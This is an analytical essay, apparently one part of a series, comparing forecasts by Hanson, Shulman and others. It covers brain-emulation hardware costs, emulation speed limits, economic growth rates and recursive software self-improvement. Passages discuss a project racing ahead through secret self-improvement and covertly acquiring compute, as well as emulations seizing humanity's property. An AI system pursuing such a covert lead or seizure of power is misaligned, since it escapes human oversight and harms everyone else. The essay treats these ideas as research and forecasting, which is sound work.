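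The dispute is more about who would hold power than how much research would get done. In Hanson's book, temporary copies do most of the work, and their originals think of the deleted hours as time they chose not to remember. So Hanson and Shulman both expect employers to benefit from restarts. Hanson's objection about merging minds matters more for research, since researchers are paid largely to learn. Shulman's group could keep a saved specialist for every field, but the specialists would still have to explain their findings to each other, as scientists do now.

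### Chips and dollars per emulation

The 2026 memo that estimates the cost of scanning a human brain also estimates the cost of running an emulation. It counts hardware in H100s, Nvidia chips common in AI data centres.

The estimate starts with a fairly detailed model in which each neuron has five compartments. Updating every neuron and synapse 10,000 times a second would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second, or about 200,000 chips. Moving data in and out of memory would raise the number of chips to between 400,000 and a million. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so over 99.9 per cent of the synapse updates would change nothing. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal arrived could run the whole simulation 10 to 50 times more efficiently, and less precise arithmetic would double the efficiency again. These savings are larger than the extra computation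 needed for long-term learning, which the original model leaves out.

After that, the number of chips depends on memory, because the computer has to store the state of every synapse, active or not, and each H100 holds only 80 gigabytes. The table gives the memo's three cases for one emulation at normal human speed. The last column shows how many emulations would fit on 1 per cent of the world's chips. The memo puts the world stock at 100 million, based on a forecast for the end of 2027.

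| Case | Memory (petabytes) | H100-class chips | Rent per hour | Emulations on 1% of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 3.5 | 40,000 | $80,000 | 25 |
| Central | 2 | 20,000 | $40,000 | 50 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 10,000 | $20,000 | 100 |

The central and optimistic cases assume that the program can discard many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still behaves properly after such pruning, so 40,000 chips is the safer figure for present methods.

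In the memo's estimate, emulations could run at up to about five times human speed, because the chips must stay synchronized. Each step of the simulation covers 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of brain time, and every chip must finish its computation and exchange signals before any chip can begin the next step. At human speed, the chips have 100 microseconds to do this, and at N times human speed they have 100/N. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds of computation per step. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for communication. At ten times, a step lasts ten microseconds, which is too short for the computation alone. At a hundred times, it lasts one microsecond, roughly the time a message takes to cross the network and return. Existing simulations are far slower, and the Fudan team's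 human-scale model ran at about 1/120th of real time.

Running an emulation at five times human speed would use the same chips, so an hour of subjective work could cost as little as $8,000. A senior professional, the memo's comparison, costs $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 times as much at best and 200 times as much at normal speed.

If fifty emulations ran at five times human speed and worked 12 hours of every subjective day, as Hanson suggests emulations might, they would do about as much work as 500 people in full-time jobs. Their chips would cost $17.5 billion a year to rent, or more than $30 million for each full-time job. The entire forecast stock of chips would support only 5,000 emulations. To run a million on 1 per cent of the stock, engineers would have to make emulation 20,000 times more efficient, so that each one fitted on a single chip.

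At these prices, the ways of multiplying an emulation's work differ greatly in cost. Storing a saved state of two petabytes for a month costs about $40,000 at the cloud prices the memo uses, as much as running the emulation for one hour. A teaching trial that put a thousand copies through one subjective month of lessons at five times human speed would occupy 20 million chips for six days and cost nearly $6 billion. Shulman's trials on millions of copies would have to wait for much cheaper emulations.

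Emulations could conceivably need far less computing power. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate, from 2020, that a computer could match the brain's cognitive work with 10¹⁵ calculations per second, about 600 times fewer than the memo's central case. If memory requirements shrank in the same proportion, the million chips that run 50 emulations could run 30,000. But Carlsmith's estimate is for performing the same tasks as a brain, which may be much easier than reproducing how a particular brain performs them. Engineers could also train a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. The memo's guess is that this would work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour. Capturing how the person's ideas develop over months might require running the full emulation for months to generate the training data.

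AI built from scratch already needs far fewer chips per copy than emulation. By the memo's estimate, the 20,000 chips that one emulation needs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models are much larger. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, Belkin (2026) finds that current AI matches or exceeds the uploaded workers of fiction at many of their tasks, including software development, and doubts that there will ever be economic demand for simulated brains.

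### Hanson's thousandfold speed

Hanson's typical emulation runs 1,000 times faster than a human, which is 200 times the memo's limit. He bases this speed on the length of a career. He expects the economy to double about every month, and an emulation at this speed would live through nearly a century in that time. He thinks that after roughly a century of experience, its mind would be too inflexible to compete with younger workers. If an emulation ran much more slowly, its job would change before its career was over.

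Hanson believes hardware could support far higher speeds. *Scales*, a chapter of his book, compares nerve fibres, which carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, with circuit boards, where signals travel at about half the speed of light, or one million to 300 million times faster. Neurons usually take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch 10 billion times faster. If a program could use 10,000 of these switching cycles to compute whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson expects cost to rise in proportion to speed until about that speed, if energy and cooling are cheap.

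This assumes Hanson's extremely parallel hardware, which is quite unlike a hall of H100s. It is built for emulation, so that the circuits do not have to work through millions of neurons at every step. Hanson also assumes that the hardware is reversible, which saves energy by undoing intermediate results instead of erasing them and giving off heat, as ordinary chips do. Heat already limits the speed of ordinary processors. Gwern notes that a standard chip running at 2 to 4 gigahertz could exceed 5 with powerful enough cooling.

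The two forecasts also differ over the speed at which memory becomes the main cost. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) explains Hanson's reasoning that doubling an emulation's speed doubles the computing it needs but leaves its memory unchanged. Slowing an emulation down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. Hanson used estimates of the brain's capacity and the prices of the time to calculate that this would happen at around one ten-billionth of human speed. In the memo's design, memory is the main cost even at normal speed, probably in large part because every synapse must be stored in the fast, expensive memory attached to the processors.

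Running the memo's model a thousand times faster than a brain would leave a tenth of a microsecond for each step. To simulate the neurons in that time, an operator would need about 110 times as many chips, or 2.2 million for a single person, even if communication between chips took no time. Communication would also be a problem, because a signal at half the speed of light travels only 15 metres in that time. Chips that simulate distant brain regions would not have to exchange signals at every step, though, because even the fastest nerve fibres take nearly a millisecond to carry a signal across ten centimetres of brain.

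Both forecasts could be right, because the memo describes emulations on 2020s chips and Hanson describes a mature industry with purpose-built hardware. But the early machines matter most if emulated researchers are to start a second transition soon after the first. To reach a thousandfold speed, they would need hardware developed before emulations arrived.

### Research that has to wait

The chamber in Gwern's title comes from the anime series *Dragon Ball Z*. People who enter it live through a year while one day passes outside, a 365-fold speed-up. Gwern looks for ways such a chamber might change the world and finds surprisingly few. Programmers could emerge after a day with a year's worth of improvements, but their company would still have to test the software in real conditions and deliver it to customers. Researchers inside could not order a missing part or email a colleague, and might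 spend months on an approach that any outsider would have told them to abandon.

An emulation would escape many of these difficulties. She could stay in contact with the outside world, although at 365 times human speed a web page that loads in one second would take about six minutes of her time. She could work on another task while she waited, or run more slowly. She could rely on power plants and chip factories outside. She would not age, so she could earn a dozen doctorates without using up her best years, though Hanson expects even emulated minds to lose flexibility with experience. Gwern concludes that people who doubt the value of speed are implicitly picturing someone locked in the chamber.

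Even with these advantages, thinking faster does not make the outside world respond any sooner. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much this matters. Let f be the share of a project's original duration that must wait for experiments or computers, and let k be the factor by which thinking speeds up. The waiting takes as long as before and everything else takes 1/k of the time, so

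speed-up = 1/(f + (1 − f)/k).

Suppose an emulated researcher thinks 1,000 times faster than a human, but 10 per cent of the time a project takes a human goes to work that faster thinking doesn't speed up. The whole project then runs 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 10, times faster, so a ten-year project still takes about a year.

| Share of the work that must wait | Thinking 5 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit at any speed |
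|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |

When half the work consists of waiting for physical processes, an emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human finishes only a little sooner than one running five times faster. The disagreement between Hanson and the memo over speed therefore matters mainly for fields such as pure mathematics, where people can do almost all the work by thinking. It matters much less for the neuroscience that would improve emulations, because neurons in a dish take just as long to mature however fast the scientist thinks.

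Laboratory work would be awkward for a very fast emulation. Hanson calculates that the natural body for someone running at a thousand times human speed would be about a millimetre tall, because larger limbs would respond too slowly for her. She would have to wait for instruments built to human scale. Computer experiments would also be slow for her, because a program that ran for an hour would take six weeks of her subjective time.

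The formula gives the time to finish one project, but an emulation could work on many at once. In the example with f at 10 per cent and k at 1,000, she would spend 99 per cent of her time waiting if she had only one project, so she could in principle keep about 110 going. Each would take as long as before, but she would complete far more of them if there were enough laboratories and computers. She might also reduce the share of waiting by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Copies of her could do the same without special hardware.

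Emulations doing AI research would need the same chips as their experiments. An employer with a million chips could run 50 emulations and no experiments, or run 25 emulations and use the other half a million chips to test their ideas.

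## How fast an emulation economy might grow and how long it might last

Emulated researchers and their experiments would compete for chips, and emulations could ease this competition by helping to build more chip factories. How soon those factories appear depends on how fast the whole economy can grow. Hanson expects an emulation economy to double in size about once a month, compared with about every 15 years for today's economy, and to last only a year or two before something else replaces it. He supports this with a pattern in the history of growth and an argument about what happens when factories can produce workers.

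### Growth since the Stone Age

The historical argument compares doubling times, the time an economy growing at a steady rate takes to double in size. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody measured output for most of that time, so the older estimates are based on population, assuming that people lived close to subsistence. He found that three eras of steady growth describe the series well. The table gives his rounded figures, with the number of doublings taken from his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*.

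| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | | 9 |
| Farming | 900 to 1,000 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | About 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Most famous inventions did not change these growth rates. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson counts writing, printing and steam engines as parts of existing eras because growth did not speed up when they arrived. He attributes the rare jumps to faster ways of growing that become possible only when the economy is large or advanced enough. For instance, farmers may have needed many specialised trades before new knowledge could spread quickly among experts.

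If another jump of the same kind occurred, growth would become another 60 to 250 times faster. Hanson's article gives the resulting doubling time as between a week and a month, but dividing a 15-year doubling time by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. His shorter range fits a statistical model from the 1998 paper, in which the industrial economy has not yet reached full speed and will eventually double every 6.3 years. A monthly doubling is still within the historical range, because it is 180 times faster than a doubling every 15 years.

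The change could be abrupt. Hanson calculates that if it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend. It might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

### An extrapolation from three eras

Hanson's forecast depends heavily on which of the two models in his 1998 paper he uses. One adds exponential curves, as if each new sector grew alongside the old economy without affecting it. The other, which he prefers, lets old and new sectors support or replace each other, so that some transitions are gradual. The models fit the record almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, but the preferred model gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the simple sum gives about three weeks to four years. In an announcement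 of the research, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson had given a range of one month to four years.

He tested both models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years, in which output grew 37-fold. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, and the preferred model only 22-fold. The preferred model has also predicted poorly since 2000. It implies that by 2020 the world economy should have been growing by about 5.5 per cent a year and doubling every 12 or 13 years. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), output took from 2000 to 2019 to double.

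The number of doublings is a poor guide to when an era ends. The industrial era has already had more doublings than the foraging or farming era did, so by that rule the next transition should already have happened. Hanson gets a date of about 2075 for it by adding an earlier era, in which the brains of the largest animals doubled in size 16 times. But brain size is not economic output, and including it makes the rule too loose to constrain the forecast much.

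Economic growth may not fall into separate eras. Roodman models it as a continuous acceleration with random shocks, in which the growth rate rises with output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output makes growth about 46 per cent faster. When he plots output against the time remaining until 2050, both on logarithmic scales, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small waves around a straight line. On this model, an economy that doubles every 15 years would have to grow more than 10,000-fold before it doubled every month. Most of the historical figures fall close to the middle of the range the model predicts, whereas Hanson had rejected a simpler accelerating curve because its average error was 10 per cent.

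Accelerating curves of this kind eventually reach infinity, and the median year for Roodman's is 2047. He does not believe this literally, but concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and could collapse as well as boom. He also cites a similar formula, published in 1960, that predicted an infinite human population on Friday 13 November 2026.

### Workers made in factories

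Hanson's economic argument does not depend on dividing history into eras. About two thirds of income in rich countries is paid directly as wages. Factories can produce more machines quickly, but each extra machine adds less without more people to operate it. If factories could also produce workers, the economy could expand by copying everything it needs, including its workforce.

The 2008 article gives three reasons why growth would speed up. Producing workers on demand might by itself double or quadruple the growth rate. The price of computing has also long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and once most workers are computers, the cost of a worker would fall at that rate too. Finally, a larger computer industry would attract more research and more users, which should make computers improve faster.

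Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put some of this into a standard growth model. Output depends on the general level of technology and on labour, ordinary capital and computers. A 1 per cent increase in each of those last three raises output by α, β and γ per cent respectively. Technology improves at rate a, the human population grows at rate h and computer prices fall at rate p. While machines only assist people, steady growth is

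growth = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ).

Once machines can replace people, the supply of labour depends on the price of computers and no longer on the birth rate:

growth = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ).

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He assumes that technology improves by 1 per cent a year, the population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 0.35. The first formula gives growth of 4.3 per cent a year, roughly what the world has experienced. The second gives 45 per cent, which doubles the economy every 18 months. Raising α, β and γ by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months, and reserving some jobs for humans lengthens it to 27 months.

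Most of this acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If p is zero, the second formula gives 4.3 per cent, no faster than today. But Hanson chose conservative assumptions, including strongly diminishing returns, so doubling all the labour, capital and computers yields much less than double the output. Without such strongly diminishing returns, an economy could grow quickly just by making more of what it already has.

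In the same model, wages fall with computer prices, possibly below what a human needs to live. People who owned land or shares could still become much richer. In his book, Hanson estimates that competition among emulations of about a thousand people would be enough to bring nearly all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

### What a monthly doubling demands

An economy that doubles every month has to duplicate its mines, power stations, factories and computers in that time. Hanson's evidence that this is possible includes a 3D printer that can make about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, he reasons, the printer could reproduce itself in five weeks. But other machines have to mine the printer's metal, refine its plastic and build the power station that supplies it.

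*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 analysis, covers the rest of the supply chain. It uses US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with data on the equipment each needs and how fast it wears out. It calculates how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself if machines did all the work, production methods stayed the same and nobody consumed more than production required. After allowing for poorer ores and construction delays, it finds a doubling time of 1.2 years with factories on a wartime schedule, or nine months if they never stopped. Even if workers cost nothing and there were no construction delays, the economy would need six months to double.

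These figures assume an economy already devoted to heavy industry. According to the analysis, the United States would probably need several years to shift to one. Ordinary consumption would slow growth further, to a doubling every 1.2 to 2.2 years in one illustration.

A monthly doubling is about nine times faster than the best case that allows for delays. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which the analysis treats as close to current best practice. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 46-fold in that time. Energy also limits growth, because a power station must generate as much energy as its construction used before it can support further growth. A later part of the series derives a maximum growth rate from the time this takes, and a monthly doubling would require that time to be no more than about six weeks.

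Better technology could raise these limits. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that calls its own estimates rough, also puts the first doubling of a robot workforce at around a year. Forethought expects costs to fall as production grows, which would speed up growth. Across the whole economy, costs have historically halved with about every three doublings of output. At that rate, going from a yearly to a monthly doubling would take about 11 doublings and perhaps five years. By Hanson's count of doublings, the emulation era would be nearly over before it reached the growth rate he assumes for it. Forethought thinks doubling times of days or weeks are eventually possible, partly because fruit flies can double their numbers in days. The last stage of growth it describes relies on nanotechnology.

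Both analyses assume that replacing a worker takes little computing power, which would not be true of early emulations. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the cost of an eight-chip server at $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and calculates that the server could replace more than a hundred workers. At that price, the 20,000 chips in the 2026 memo's central estimate for a single emulation would cost about $1.1 billion. Running at five times human speed and working 12 hours of every subjective day, the emulation would do about 22,000 hours of work a year. That work would be worth $4.4 million at a senior professional's rate, so the emulation would take about 240 years to pay for its hardware.

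The cost of that hardware would have to fall 240-fold for it to pay for itself within a year. If prices halved every two years, as in Hanson's model, this would take about 16 years, though more efficient software or purpose-built chips could shorten the wait. Rapid growth might therefore begin long after the first emulation, unless hardware was already cheap when that emulation arrived.

### Caplan's objections

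The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" on Econlib (2016). He argues that the real economy has hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, and that even the most welcoming country would have some. If emulations were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual speed. He also gives the idea a near-zero probability before looking at the evidence, and considers a pattern in past growth rates far too weak to change his mind. In a shorter Econlib assessment, he predicts that the world economy will never double in a year, let alone a month.

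In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replies that Caplan seems to accept his main theoretical point, that standard models can predict much faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers. The 1998 paper also answers the argument from prior probability by arguing that a correct forecast of the next growth rate would have seemed just as fantastic before farming or industry. This is a fair reason not to put the probability of such growth near zero, but it does not show that any bottleneck would go away.

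One of Caplan's readers asked what emulations would produce in such quantities, and for whom. Hanson answered that most of the output would be what emulations need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and communication lines. Growth of this kind requires investors or emulations to keep putting nearly everything they earn into more hardware, but it does not require people to buy twice as much every month.

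Caplan's prediction that the economy won't double monthly is better supported than his stronger prediction that it won't double even annually. A monthly doubling would require production methods that nobody has demonstrated at scale. The supply-chain calculations, however, already include mining and construction delays and still give a doubling time of about a year, so the stronger prediction has to depend on politics or on some task that machines cannot do.

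### A year or two, or more than a decade

Hanson estimates that the era would last a year or two by multiplying a doubling time of weeks or months by the number of doublings in earlier eras. Ten monthly doublings would take ten months and multiply output by 1,024. The table applies ten doublings to the other estimates and shows how much time emulations would experience at Hanson's typical speed and at the fastest speed the 2026 memo considers feasible on current chips.

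| Estimate | Doubling time | Ten doublings | Experienced at 1,000 times human speed | Experienced at 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's preferred historical model | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 3 to 5 months | 250 to 440 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Figure used in Hanson's book | 1 month | 10 months | 830 years | 4 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion*, nothing consumed | 9 months to 1.2 years | 7.5 to 12 years | 7,500 to 12,000 years | 38 to 60 years |
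| Hanson's model of machine intelligence | 18 months | 15 years | 15,000 years | 75 years |

An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience two thousand years in two calendar years, or about twenty of the century-long careers that Hanson imagines. At five times human speed, it would experience ten years, barely enough for a scientist to complete a doctorate and a few projects. If the era lasted for a fixed number of doublings, slower growth would give emulated researchers more time, both on the calendar and in their own experience. But there is no economic reason why the number of doublings must be fixed. The era would end when someone developed whatever came next, and that might depend more on research than on the size of the economy.

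A civilisation of fast emulations would also have to remain stable for a very long time as its members experience it. Caplan points out that if each generation of emulations had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humanity's property, the chance in a single calendar year would be around 40 per cent. The same reasoning applies to wars and revolutions among the emulations, which could end the era without any new technology.

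### Guesses about the following era

In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson looks for signs of what might come after emulations. He observes that people acquired new ways of calculating and communicating around the middle of each past era. Foragers developed reasoning and language, farmers developed mathematics and writing, and industrial societies developed computers and electronic communication. None of these changed the growth rate at the time, but he finds it hard to imagine each following era without them.

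If the pattern continued, a similar pair would appear during the emulation era. One of his candidates is a better language for describing and manipulating something like brain states, which emulations could use to share thoughts more directly and to pass some of their thinking to additional hardware. The other is a descendant of combinatorial prediction markets, in which traders bet on combinations of events and prices combine their knowledge. This would help emulations pool beliefs on a wide range of subjects.

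In the same post, Hanson recalls that ice ages, the rise and fall of empires, and business cycles each lasted about a third of their era's doubling time, so an emulation economy that doubled every month might have booms and slumps lasting about a week. He calls his ideas about the next innovations crude speculation from three data points. The choice of examples weakens them further, because each era produced so many inventions that anyone looking for a suitable pair near the middle has plenty to choose from.

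## Emulations that improve their own software

An emulation economy that grows by building computers can grow only as fast as its factories can make them. Emulated programmers might increase their numbers without new computers by finding ways to run each emulation on less hardware. If they halved the hardware each emulation needs, the same computers could run twice as many programmers, who might achieve the next halving sooner. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly further savings become harder to find.

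### Shulman's model

In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Shulman described the loop with three quantities. Knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving the emulation design. Hardware, h, is the computing power available to the project. Efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore has h·e researchers, and together they add h·e researcher-years to s every year:

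ds/dt = h·e(s).

Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run and did not specify how efficiency depends on knowledge. The simplest assumption is e = c·s^β, where c is a constant and β measures how strongly research raises efficiency. Doubling all the research ever done doubles efficiency if β is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if β is 0.5.

Let s₀ be the knowledge at the start, N the initial number of emulated researchers, and T = s₀/N the time they would need to match all earlier research at their initial pace. The solution then depends on β:

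- Below 1, s = s₀·(1 + (1 − β)·t/T)^(1/(1 − β)). Knowledge keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year.
- At exactly 1, s = s₀·exp(t/T). Knowledge doubles at a steady rate, once every 0.69T.
- Above 1, the formula for β below 1 still holds, but the bracket shrinks to zero at t = T/(β − 1), when s becomes infinite.

Suppose the first emulation took 10,000 researcher-years and the project can then run a million emulated researchers. T is then a hundredth of a year, or 3.65 days. For β = 0.5, knowledge grows tenfold in 16 days. For β = 1, it doubles every 2.5 days, and for β = 1.5, it becomes infinite after 7 days. With only 1,000 emulated researchers, these times are 1,000 times as long, or 43, 7 and 20 years respectively.

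Efficiency matters more than knowledge to anyone paying for hardware. The table shows how long the million researchers would take to raise it.

| β | 10 times as efficient | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1 | 8 days | 17 days | 25 days |
| 1.5 | 3.9 days | 5.7 days | 6.6 days |

### What more hardware changes

Shulman claimed that the amount of hardware determines whether software improvement becomes explosive. With little hardware, he argued, diminishing returns may cancel out each improvement, but with ten times the hardware needed for steady doubling, there would be "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

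His equation doesn't support this. If we measure time in units that shrink as hardware grows (τ = h·t), the equation becomes ds/dτ = e(s), which doesn't contain h. A project with ten times the hardware therefore goes through the same history ten times faster, whatever the relationship between knowledge and efficiency. If progress slows down on a small computer, it also slows down on a large one. In the power-law version, the shape of the curve depends on β, not h.

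He also wrote that steady doubling would require a different relationship between e and s for every value of h. With a power law, steady doubling requires only that β equal 1. The constant c would have to change with h only to keep the doubling time the same.

But to people outside the project, the speed of progress may matter more than whether it is accelerating. With β at 0.5, a million researchers would make emulations ten times cheaper to run in about two months. Outsiders would probably call that an explosion, even though progress was slowing. A thousand researchers would need 180 years to do the same. Hardware also determines when the loop begins to matter, because human engineers would do most of the research until the emulations outnumbered them.

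Shulman expected the project to start with millions of copies. Emulated engineers would be worth using once they cost less than human ones, and at that price a country's server farms could run millions of them. He added that a few thousand human engineers would still be making good progress then, so the easy improvements would not have run out.

The 2026 memo's hardware estimates suggest a much slower start. Emulations would cost far more than human engineers, and 1 per cent of the world's chips would do the work of only about 500 people. T would then be 20 years, and even with β at 1.5 the curve would take 40 years to reach infinity. Human engineers, other AI systems or cheaper chips would have to eliminate most of the initial cost before emulations contributed much to improving themselves.

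### Duplicated effort and a limit on efficiency

A million researchers do not make a thousand times as much progress as a thousand, because many of them try the same ideas. Economists represent this with an exponent λ between 0 and 1:

ds/dt = (h·e)^λ.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses λ = 0.6 for research on AI software. At that value, a thousand times as many researchers make progress only 63 times faster. Duplicated work also changes the condition for acceleration to λβ > 1. Even if β is 1.5, λβ is only 0.9, so progress slows down.

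Davidson and Houlden apply this penalty to extra copies but not to extra speed, because one person thinking faster does not repeat her own work. Leaving aside the need for experiments, 30 copies of a researcher would count as about eight researchers, while one copy running 30 times faster would count as 30. This favours emulations if they can run very fast, but according to the 2026 memo, present chips could run them at no more than about five times human speed.

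Efficiency also has a maximum, since every emulation needs some hardware. As a project approaches that maximum, the number of emulated researchers levels off, and knowledge then grows by a constant amount each year. Growth therefore never becomes infinite, and how far efficiency can rise matters most.

Hanson expected engineers to find "several orders of magnitude of efficiency gains" easily at first, after which further gains would be hard. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make the software that much more efficient without understanding it well enough to upgrade the minds themselves, which would be a bigger change than the gain in efficiency. Hanson replied that he was measuring the gains relative to a first emulation that would probably contain far more biological detail than it needed.

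The 2026 memo's figure of 20,000 chips per emulation already reflects some of those easy gains, such as skipping inactive synapses. Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain's abilities would allow roughly another 600-fold reduction. If that were the limit, the loop would end before efficiency reached the last column of the table.

### The dispute over a runaway lead

Shulman was replying to a scenario Hanson had posted the same day, in which dozens of groups try to build an emulation once a 1 per cent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade, but one eventually succeeds. Hanson expected its nearest rival to be at most about a year behind, because he could not imagine many different ways to emulate a brain and because news of a success would attract enormous investment.

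The leader would then try every shortcut it could think of, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Once an emulation cost much less than workers in some profession, the leader would start selling copies, despite the risk of leaks. Customers and regulators might take months or years to accept them. Hanson thought the owners could make trillions of dollars, and that a leading country might become as dominant as Britain once was, but he did not expect anyone to take over the world.

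Shulman thought the leader would gain more from using its emulations to improve its own software than from selling them. It could scan its own engineers, who already knew the design, run the emulations at high speed while they studied whatever else they needed, and then copy them. A rival would still have to recruit from a few thousand human experts.

He expected a government to nationalise the project as soon as it understood what the project had, and to provide the hardware. If a private company somehow avoided nationalisation, its emulations could make music, games and books to sell online without revealing who had made them. The company could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives for time on their server farms.

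Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that making emulations cheaply would earn the leader a profit, but other rich groups could also spend money on research. Yudkowsky objected that whoever had the cheapest emulations would also get the cheapest research, including research on making emulations cheaper.

Hanson replied that using emulations in-house has an opportunity cost. If a customer would pay $200 an hour for an emulated engineer, using that engineer in-house costs the project $200 an hour in lost income, even if the hardware is cheap. He added that if companies gained much by supplying themselves at cost, they would combine into large cooperatives. In practice, conglomerates are usually more efficient when broken up, unless their businesses have some other reason to belong together.

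This argument works well once there is a market for emulations, but less well before the first sale. Shulman pointed out that the project would lose its exclusive knowledge of the design if it sold emulations, because it could not rely on courts to protect that knowledge. The project might therefore earn more by waiting and improving its software first. James Miller, an economist who joined the discussion, noted that a rival with good prospects could borrow as much as it needed. But as long as the project kept its emulations to itself, the rival could spend that money only on human researchers, and it would not find millions of qualified ones to hire.

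Hanson and Shulman also disagreed about secrecy. Hanson argued that humans gained their vast lead over other animals because useful innovations could not pass between species, whereas information leaks easily between human groups. Shulman replied that companies and armed forces often keep technical secrets for at least several months.

In the model, a leader that began with 1,000 emulated researchers would increase its efficiency by only 5 to 17 per cent during a one-year lead, for values of β between 0.5 and 1.5. With a million researchers, its efficiency after the year would be 51 times higher if β were 0.5, and would reach any plausible limit if β were 1 or more. Even if secrets lasted only a month, a million researchers would increase efficiency about fivefold in that time with β at 0.5.

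Hanson's scenario is therefore more plausible when hardware is scarce, and Shulman's when it is abundant. Duplicated effort narrows the difference. Suppose 1,000 researchers progressed at the same initial rate as before, but λ were 0.6. For β = 0.5, a million researchers would then gain about threefold in a year, instead of 51-fold. A threefold cost advantage would be very profitable, but rivals could plausibly catch up.

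### Estimates from AI research

Nobody can measure β for emulations, because none exist. The best evidence comes from AI, where economists have tried to estimate returns to software research. Their usual measure, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total past research doubles. If both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research. The data normally include every researcher, even those who duplicate each other's work, so r corresponds to λβ in Shulman's model. On fixed hardware, progress accelerates if r is above 1.

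Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with AI systems that write research papers. One system writes a paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, every doubling takes 25 per cent less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. The threshold between slowing and accelerating progress is a twofold increase in papers per doubling, which corresponds to r = 1.

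Eth and Davidson collect estimates of r from several kinds of software. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method for allocating resources), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to leading AI systems, and its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. After allowing for improvements in what AI can do as well as what it costs, their best guess for AI software is 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of computing power stops growing, because researchers need computers for experiments.

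Davidson and Houlden start from the image-recognition figure of 1.4 and adjust it step by step:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to larger computers with new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Returns decline by 2030 | 1.2 |

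Their range is 0.4 to 3.6, and they give about a 60 per cent chance that progress would accelerate at first. Several of these adjustments are educated guesses, and together they raise the estimate nearly threefold, then lower it to slightly below where it started.

Two papers from 2026 put r close to 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) defines efficiency much as Shulman does, as the amount of AI research that a unit of computing power can do on tasks AI can already perform. He estimates that this efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. That gives r = 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52.

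In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate a return of almost exactly 1, because they estimate that efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. Their efficiency figure is for training AI, and their measure of research input includes computers as well as people. Their estimate of growth in research input may be too low for 2026. They cite OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input is now growing faster than they assume, and efficiency is not, the true return is lower.

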